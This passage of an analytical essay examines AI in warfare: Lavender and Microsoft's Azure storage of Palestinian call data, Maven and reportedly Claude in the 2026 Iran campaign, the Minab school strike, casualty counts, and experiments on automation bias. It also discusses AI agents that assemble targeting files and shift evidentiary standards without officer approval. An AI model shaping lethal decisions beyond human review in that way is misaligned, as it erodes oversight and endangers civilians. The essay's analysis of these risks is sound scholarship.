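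The two accounts of the human check may contradict each other less than they seem to, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination while a targeting cell under pressure checks only the target's voice. Review logs would settle the question, but the army has not published any. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, RUSI, a British defence institute, similarly says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but it finds that the evidence points to the use of AI for speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) went further, concluding that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

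Under either account Lavender is a decision-support system, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have touched it.

### What the army used from Microsoft

The army developed Lavender itself, but it also bought storage and general-purpose AI from American companies, mainly Microsoft, which rents out computing power and software through its cloud platform, Azure. In early 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that dozens of army units had bought Azure services and sales had risen steeply during the war.

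Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so an army can use them without a contract with OpenAI. The Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had climbed by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the October attack. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft holds the customer's account when it sells the models through Azure. OpenAI then has to rely on Microsoft to notice misuse and act on it, whatever OpenAI's own terms prohibit. The AP's multiple is a poor guide to volume without the starting level, and it does not show what officers asked the models to do.

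Microsoft has confirmed that it sold the Defence Ministry AI services, including language translation. It declined to answer the AP's written questions about how its models helped to translate, sort and analyse intelligence for choosing airstrike targets, according to the report in Fortune. If an analyst knows a suspect only through translated calls, a mistranslated phrase could count against the suspect in targeting decisions.

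The most detailed investigation was +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint project with Local Call and the Guardian published on 6 August 2025. It drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and reported that Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 and won support for a segregated area of Azure. Unit 8200 had stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers before Azure allowed it to store those of millions of Palestinians. Staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

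The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the army said Microsoft "is not and has not been working" with it on storing or processing data.

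### A review that did not open the files

Microsoft (2025) had announced in May, after protests by employees, that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on the government cloud that other firms provided to the ministry. The review is therefore weak evidence about how its technology was used on those systems.

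The August report gave Microsoft a specific unit, kind of data and location to investigate. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that Microsoft's standard terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. The AP story in SecurityWeek went somewhat further than Smith did, reporting that the company had determined that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

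The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found that the ministry was using AI services as well as Azure storage in the Netherlands. The use of Azure storage contradicts the army's statement that Microsoft had no part in storing its data. The review does not establish what the recordings contained, so the public still depends on the journalists' sources for that.

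Microsoft switched off specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and left the rest of the relationship in place. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, states that the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The summary mentions press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

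The summary adds almost no facts to Smith's announcement. The Decoder noted that it omits staff departures at Microsoft Israel. In May 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Amnesty International and three other groups had asked Microsoft to publish its findings, shortly before reports that the company had fired its country manager for Israel. Microsoft has since faced a privacy complaint in the Netherlands. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), two advocacy groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry had warned of the risk of keeping intelligence in Europe, where human-rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

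### Why Microsoft could enforce this term

Microsoft could act because the data was stored on its own machines. Its billing records showed what the ministry was using, and it could end a subscription without the army's cooperation. If Unit 8200 had run the same software on its own servers, Microsoft would not have had those records or been able to cut off the service.

The kind of breach also mattered, because a supplier can detect mass surveillance more easily than misuse in targeting. Storing a whole population's calls takes an enormous amount of space, so a supplier can find signs of it in an account without listening to the calls. But a translated conversation looks the same in the company's records whether an analyst uses it to find a hostage or to choose a house to bomb. Microsoft's terms appear to cover such harm. Its May statement described a ban on using its services to injure people,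 and The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* (2025) reported that the company does not permit the services to be used to identify military targets. Yet Microsoft's September announcement cited only surveillance, even though three of the journalists' sources had spoken of airstrikes.

Microsoft also needed outside help, because its first review, despite full access to its own staff, had missed what reporters then found. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Employees and investors had also put pressure on Microsoft. An employee letter in May had carried 1,515 signatures, and in July sixty investors had demanded better monitoring of customers, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*. But Microsoft had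 a financial reason to resist this pressure, a contract it had internally valued at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft has since opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously and promised stricter review before it signs national-security contracts. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An engineer who holds a foreign government's clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling head office.

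## The 2026 air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a joint campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its opening phase lasted 40 days and ended in a truce on 8 April, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network. On the first morning of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People still disagree about whether AI played any part in the strike. American commanders spoke openly about AI during the war, but they have released almost nothing about how staff checked its results.

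### A thousand targets on the first day

The joint assault hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The American total reached 11,000 by 31 March, according to the administration's count in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, and passed 13,000 after 38 days. Both totals average just over 340 targets a day (11,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 344 and 13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342). O'Connor gives the 13,000 figure for the end of the first month, which would mean about 430 a day, but the later date is probably right because it yields nearly the same daily rate as the 31 March count.

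Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That cannot have been the rate of strikes for the whole campaign, since 38 days at that rate would have produced 38,000, and American forces struck about 13,000 targets. If they struck 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 324 a day over the other 37. The software may well have proposed more targets than American forces struck, but the Pentagon has not released the number it proposed.

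Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the target counts that the American and Israeli militaries had published by 6 March with those from their earlier wars. The first days in Iran had the highest daily rate of any of these campaigns in recent decades, roughly twice that of Israel's first days of bombing in Gaza. Outsiders can't check the official figures, and it isn't clear what counts as one target. A naval base might count once, or once for every building on it. Any errors in the figures also affect the comparison, but the gap is so large that even considerable inconsistency in counting would not eliminate it.

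The first day's total is weak evidence of how fast AI can find targets. Planners almost certainly drew much of the opening list from databases that analysts had built over years, as they did with the Minab school. Later in a war, staff need new targets. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, warned Washington that few listed targets remained, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Software can search more images and reports, but it can't increase the number of military sites worth bombing. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

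### What AI did, and who says so

The best-supported claim about AI in the campaign is that American forces used it. Less than two weeks into the war, Cooper said publicly that they were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to help leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven, the military's main targeting platform, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Officials had little reason to lie about using Maven, though they had reason to exaggerate how well it worked.

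The evidence about Anthropic's Claude is good but less direct. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a March Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used the model in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on the company. The Brennan Center described Claude at the time as part of Maven, where it sped up the analysis of targets and simulated battlefield scenarios. Shoker and Dorsey write that language models identified and ranked targets in Iran. These accounts agree, but they may share sources, and no public document confirms them. The military plausibly kept using Claude after the ban, because a headquarters would have struggled to remove a component of its targeting software just as a war was starting.

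"Target identification" could mean, for example, that Claude proposed sites no analyst had considered, or that it summarised reports about sites already on a list. In the second case, its summaries could still have misled a reviewer, but someone else chose the sites.

The Decoder makes the strongest claim, citing earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that is right, and if forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, they accepted nearly every suggestion. More likely, somebody confused the number of strikes with the number of suggestions. Maven could also reportedly process 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, which makes such a mix-up easier.

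Cooper also insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News, a news aggregator whose summary doesn't make clear whether he meant Minab or American strikes in general. Maven is supposed to require a person's approval, and nobody has produced evidence that the software launched a strike on its own. What the approving officers looked at is much less certain. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. An officer who received both a proposed target and its legal assessment from the same system would have needed another source to check either one.

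### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on the inner edge of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). American databases listed the site as a naval facility. CNN reported that the building had been a school since at least 2016. Children as young as six were in class on the morning of 28 February when the missiles struck.

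The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Shalev (2026) notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the United States is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks. Amnesty International studied 28 videos and 30 photographs, including images of munition remnants and of the strike on the neighbouring compound. Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or to the families of the dead because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

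Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, of whom 123 were children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some outlets report as the total and others as the number of children, with another 14 adults killed. The two lower counts are the best available because they differ by only one death and break the victims down in some detail. Some doubt remains because Iran refused to let the UN mission into the country and answered only about a quarter of its requests for information, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, a CNN report by Yeung (2026).

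In September the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It reached the same finding about a strike that killed 22 civilians the same day in the city of Lamerd, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the mission's report credible. Earlier, a White House spokesperson said that the United States "does not target civilians" (Michigan Public, 2026).

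The US military's own inquiry into the school strike has lasted longer than the 40-day campaign. One US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site. But President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's results, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible.

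Independent investigators then gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. An official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In May Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor found that the report was still unpublished on 26 November.

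### Old data, ignored warnings and the machine

Almost every account of the error begins with outdated intelligence, from which Central Command took the coordinates. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it, but the military's systems did not share the note with the people who needed it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the base, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

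The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so an out-of-date entry shouldn't be enough to cause a strike. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to these sources, the decision directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, this was not automation bias, because the alerts worked and officials overrode them.

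Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, had reached the same view without inside knowledge. He told Military Times that the missile almost certainly flew to the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. The dates partly support the officials. Claude can't have created the original error, because analysts had classified the building as a naval facility, and one of them had noticed the mistake, years before Palantir connected Claude to classified networks in late 2024.

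AI may still have helped to carry the error forward. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". This is some evidence tying AI to the strike, but it consists of officials' opinions about how people used the software. The Pentagon has not released any record of what Maven or Claude displayed about the site, or of who reviewed it.

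Over-reliance on Maven could have started with an ordinary assumption. Suppose Maven imported the old entry, ranked it, matched it with a missile and placed it on the map beside hundreds of entries that analysts had checked that month. An officer would see a complete file and might assume that a system with so much data had already compared the site with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

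If one target in 1,000 has an entry as badly out of date as Minab's, a force that strikes 40 targets will probably hit none of these, while a force that strikes 13,000 should expect to hit about 13. The error rate is hypothetical, but at any given rate the expected number of such strikes grows in proportion to the number of targets struck, even if AI makes no mistakes of its own.

Software might also have prevented the strike. Vision models are good at comparing new satellite images with old ones, and the new walls at Minab were visible from above. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. But the Pentagon had built a layer for Maven that shows civilian surroundings. The unpublished inquiry might show whether that layer covered Minab and whether anyone consulted it.

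According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. This finding is still compatible with a mistaken identification, because officers can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe belongs to a navy.

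A false identification may still be unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement of 12 March, argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong if CNN's sources are right about the alerts, because a check that the software was already prompting users to make was surely feasible.

O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655, in which the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Defenders of AI can fairly cite the case as evidence that people misidentified civilians long before Maven. It also weakens the assurance that a person makes the final decision, because people made that decision aboard the *Vincennes*.

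### What Anthropic knew

Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in the school strike. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept. His answer is believable because Claude ran inside another company's software on classified networks, where Anthropic could see only what the military allowed. For the same reason, his answer is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved.

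Microsoft could see Unit 8200's billing records but still needed journalists to tell it where to look. Anthropic can draw on months of press coverage about Minab, but that coverage can't replace access to the system's logs.

Better information might not have revealed any breach. Even if Claude had ranked the school as a target, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a strike that an officer approved.

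### Counting the civilian dead

Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. By 19 June, the group had tracked 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries (Airwars, 2026). For each incident, its researchers collect news reports and social-media posts and keep a dated copy of each one, with a translation where necessary. Others can check this evidence, but the method misses deaths that nobody reported, and the internet shutdown in Iran must have hidden some.

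An earlier count suggests a similar scale. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), by Human Rights Activists in Iran, CIVIC and Airwars, reports that American and Israeli airstrikes had killed at least 1,443 civilians by 23 March, including at least 217 children. Human Rights Activists in Iran recorded the deaths, and the organisations call these totals "verified minimums". Airwars identified at least 130 separate incidents of civilian harm.

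Other counts differ. Iran's Martyrs Foundation, a state body, counted 3,468 people killed, including 1,460 civilians, according to *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign*. *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), by the Kurdish human-rights group Hengaw, gives a total more than twice as high but fewer civilians. The two counts differ far more on fighters than on civilians, perhaps because the Iranian state has a motive to understate its military losses. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives the widest range, from 1,030 to 2,362 civilian deaths. NIAC attributes the uncertainty partly to the blackout and partly to the condition of the bodies, about 40 per cent of which were initially unidentifiable.

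The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own civilian death count for the campaign. Shoker and Dorsey cite a separate Airwars investigation of a Pentagon report as evidence of a gap between the department's claims of precision and the harm it acknowledges.

Airwars' figure averages about 42 civilian deaths a day, compared with the 300 a day that Shoker and Dorsey cite for the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq. By Rudaw's count, the United States and Israel struck around 17,000 sites in the 40 days, or about ten for every civilian death that Airwars recorded. Supporters of AI targeting could find some encouragement in these figures, but the Iraq campaign included a ground invasion, and the Iranian figure is probably too low. The counts also combine American and Israeli strikes, so they can't show how many people American forces killed, let alone how many deaths AI caused or prevented.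 The strike on the school, which resulted from a single wrong database entry, accounts for about one in eleven of the civilian deaths in Airwars' count.

### How long reviewers could have looked

Feldstein told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Testing this with the review-time formula requires the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not published. The Scarlet Dragon cell of about 20 people and the Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 provide a rough range. The table assumes that each reviewer spends all of a twelve-hour workday reviewing targets.

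| Reviewers | 1,000 targets in a day | 342 targets in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 70 hours |

The resulting total reviewer time per target ranges from enough for a hurried look to enough for a thorough investigation, and the public evidence can't show which is closer to the truth. Feldstein may be right, but this arithmetic supports the claim only if the cell was small.

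Other assumptions matter as much as the number of staff. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject, so if they turned down two for every one that forces struck, the 14 minutes would fall to about five. But staff could have checked most of the opening list before the war. Twenty people working on those 1,000 targets for 30 days beforehand would have had more than seven hours for each. The first-day total may also include Israeli strikes, which American staff did not necessarily review. These figures are averages, and the strike on Khamenei must have taken far more staff time than a strike on a warehouse would.

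An outsider judging the quality of review would need to know how many people checked targets, how many candidates they rejected, and when someone last compared each site with current evidence. For Minab, the date of the last check is probably the most important. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones. Reviewers using only the old file would probably have confirmed the error even if they had spent seven hours on it, but they might have found the school within ten minutes if they had looked at a current photograph.

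## What experiments show about officers who get AI advice

Researchers can use staff numbers and working hours to estimate the most time officers could have spent looking at a target, but not to tell whether an officer who looked would have disagreed with the software. For that, they need cases where they know the right answer, which are rare in war. In an experiment, they can ask people to identify something, give them bad advice some of the time, and count how many follow it.

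People can also show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and reject good advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a deadly case of aversion. According to the paper, the cruiser's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew rejected the system's advice.

### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

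Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for both errors. In May 2025 they invited the 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

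Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. Participants did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave their own answer, and then a "team member" offered an identification, which they could adopt or ignore. Three things varied at random: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants got no advice and their first answer stood.

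Kahn and colleagues measured the errors using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, and not switching when the AI was right as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
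| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve (8.3 per cent), less than half as often as the public (18.2 per cent). The cadet figure rests on only 20 switches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent. The gap between the groups may be wider than these rates suggest. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably right more often. If both groups did as well in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers (8.3 ÷ 0.77) and 35 per cent of the public's (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

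The aversion figures are much weaker evidence. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so a figure of 45 per cent means participants kept their answer in roughly nine of every ten rounds with good advice. In many of those rounds they had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The near-identical figures therefore don't show that cadets and civilians distrust AI equally.

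Kahn and colleagues think military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, probably explains why cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, though they say they can't prove it. Their regression offers little evidence that the AI teaching helped, because once they had separated cadets from civilians, people with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets may have been better at the task. They could usually tell the aircraft apart, whereas the public did little better than chance, and five practice rounds measure skill too crudely to adjust fully for that difference. The groups also differed in nationality and took the survey three years apart, while chatbots were spreading.

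Cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from an AI (6.5 per cent of the time) as on advice from a human (6.1 per cent). But they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive" testing (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible outside the experiment, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who has a supplier's assurance that a model passed thorough tests, but hasn't seen its error rate, is in a similar position.

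### Where other experiments agree and clash

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had first given the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, including the 702. The probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. If it holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make them rely on it more than no course would. But a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. The West Point analysis found no effect of AI background, perhaps because it tested for a straight-line relationship, which would miss a curve.

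The same survey came closest to testing time pressure. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, and they always came last, so the result can't show how much the shorter time limit mattered.

The largest military study found aversion to AI advice, rather than the automation bias many critics had expected. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an operational targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would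 cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that more detailed information eliminated the difference, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

At West Point, by contrast, whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Lower stakes may explain this, since the cadets only had to name an aircraft, while the Israelis had to approve a strike that might kill civilians. The experiments also measured different things. Personnel who approve fewer strikes recommended by a machine than by analysts may still trust both too much. Removing that gap is an improvement only if the strikes people then approve are good ones.

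In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers videos of a stranger near friendly troops. Participants aimed a remote weapon with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of a vision model, and others had none. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether participants made the lawful choice. Correct labels could have helped, because in one set of clips participants did much worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle.

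The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the instructions warned that labels could be wrong. Participants could also see the object for themselves, which is much harder for an analyst who has only a few grey pixels and impossible for one who has only a name on a list.

Cadets and trainees are years away from commanding a targeting cell, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. These officers evidently don't claim to trust AI unconditionally, but a survey of attitudes can't show how they would handle a queue of targets.

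Unlike the aircraft and video experiments, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a language model, in a civilian experiment with 30 people in each group. Among users who trusted the model highly, over-reliance was 56.4 per cent with an ordinary assistant and 42.4 per cent with one that adapted its explanations to the user's trust, including by offering counter-arguments. Under-reliance among distrustful users fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent. These results suggest that an interface can reduce both errors, though the groups were too small to give precise percentages.

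### How speed could weaken judgement

Suppose an analyst has 12 minutes to review an image of the vehicle in the wooded valley. The AI has already drawn a box around the vehicle and labelled it "launcher, 0.87". Speed could weaken the analyst's judgement in several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

Maven puts its yellow box on the image from the start, so the analyst sees the label before forming an opinion and may anchor on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites civilian research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system if they saw its answer before forming their own. The aircraft experiments could not detect this effect because participants committed to an answer before the advice arrived. The West Point error rate may understate the errors people would make with a system that shows its label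 first. In the Australian videos, labels shown from the start had no detectable effect, so a clear view of the object may be enough to counter anchoring.

The analyst should next look for evidence against the label, such as an older image or a report of timber lorries in the valley. This check is easy to skip because the file looks complete without it. Horowitz and Kahn report that earlier research links time pressure to automation bias, but none of the military experiments described here varied the time limit alone. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that human judgement becomes "increasingly procedural" when recommendations come too fast to question. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show how many more bad targets officers would approve if they had 12 minutes instead of two hours.

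The file then goes to a lawyer and a commander. The analyst may check it less carefully because they will review it too, and the lawyer and commander may check it less carefully because the analyst already has. Dobos and colleagues describe a related concern in the literature called moral buffering, in which people feel less guilt about a decision if they can share the blame with a machine or the chain of command. Their experiment did not measure it. Applying these ideas to targeting staff is an inference.

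Lack of practice would take longer to have an effect. An analyst who spends a year confirming labels may get worse at recognising launchers unaided, and so at noticing a wrong label. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which argues that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They cite evidence that skills fade in civilian work, but applying it to targeting is again an inference. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, far too short to detect such a decline.

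Better software could make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An improved vision model would produce fewer wrong labels, but analysts would be less likely to question those that remained.

Even if officers reviewed each file carefully, that would not settle how many targets the army should strike. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Software removes some of that restraint by nominating more targets, even if officers distrust its nominations. For example, if officers approve 60 per cent of 100 targets nominated by analysts, the army strikes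 60, but if they approve only 30 per cent of 1,000 nominated by software, it strikes 300.

Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding. The two scholars consider, as one remedy, a rule that presumes an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The rule could backfire if commanders treated the threshold as the amount of harm they were allowed to cause.

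### When an agent assembles the file

The analyst in the valley example can still look at the image. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses AI agents that decide what information reaches the analyst. Such an agent combines a language model with tools like databases and sensors. It plans its steps, stores the results, and repeats the process until it meets its goal. A commander might ask it, in plain language, to find which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could divide the request into smaller tasks, send a drone for another look, reconcile conflicting reports, and settle on an answer.

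Davidovic argues that this takes initiative away from people, including decisions about what evidence to collect next and when to consult a human. It also takes away interpretation, such as deciding what the commander's order requires and what the conflicting reports mean taken together. The agent's memory can also change the standard of proof. If the agent's records show that tree shade once altered a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a less confident match next time without any officer approving the change.

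Davidovic argues that an officer's approval of a strike is not enough unless human judgement is part of the explanation for why one target was struck and not another. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the crime scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police officer's omission is the main reason an innocent person faces trial. An AI agent that fuses data for a military officer is in the same position as the police officer.

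People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but Davidovic points out that its plans and memory keep changing afterwards, so the designers' intentions may not explain what it did in a particular case. People could also supervise the agent as it works, but Davidovic thinks only another AI system could keep up. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the software was performing properly, rather than whether a truck is a lawful target.

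The argument is strongest on responsibility. It is less convincing when it treats the problem as wholly new, because commanders have always relied on files that other people assembled, and human analysts also leave things out. But a commander can question an analyst who omitted a report, and the army can discipline that analyst. As a partial solution, an army could require an AI agent to list the evidence it set aside, much as legal systems can oblige police to disclose evidence that helps the accused, though somebody would need time to read the list.

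Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does call for agents in work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

### What training and design can protect

The West Point results suggest that training may help, and Mitchell and colleagues list design measures that could also help. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the machine's. Managers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and can check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Staff can regularly do some of the work without AI, and people who benefit from an approval can stay out of the review.

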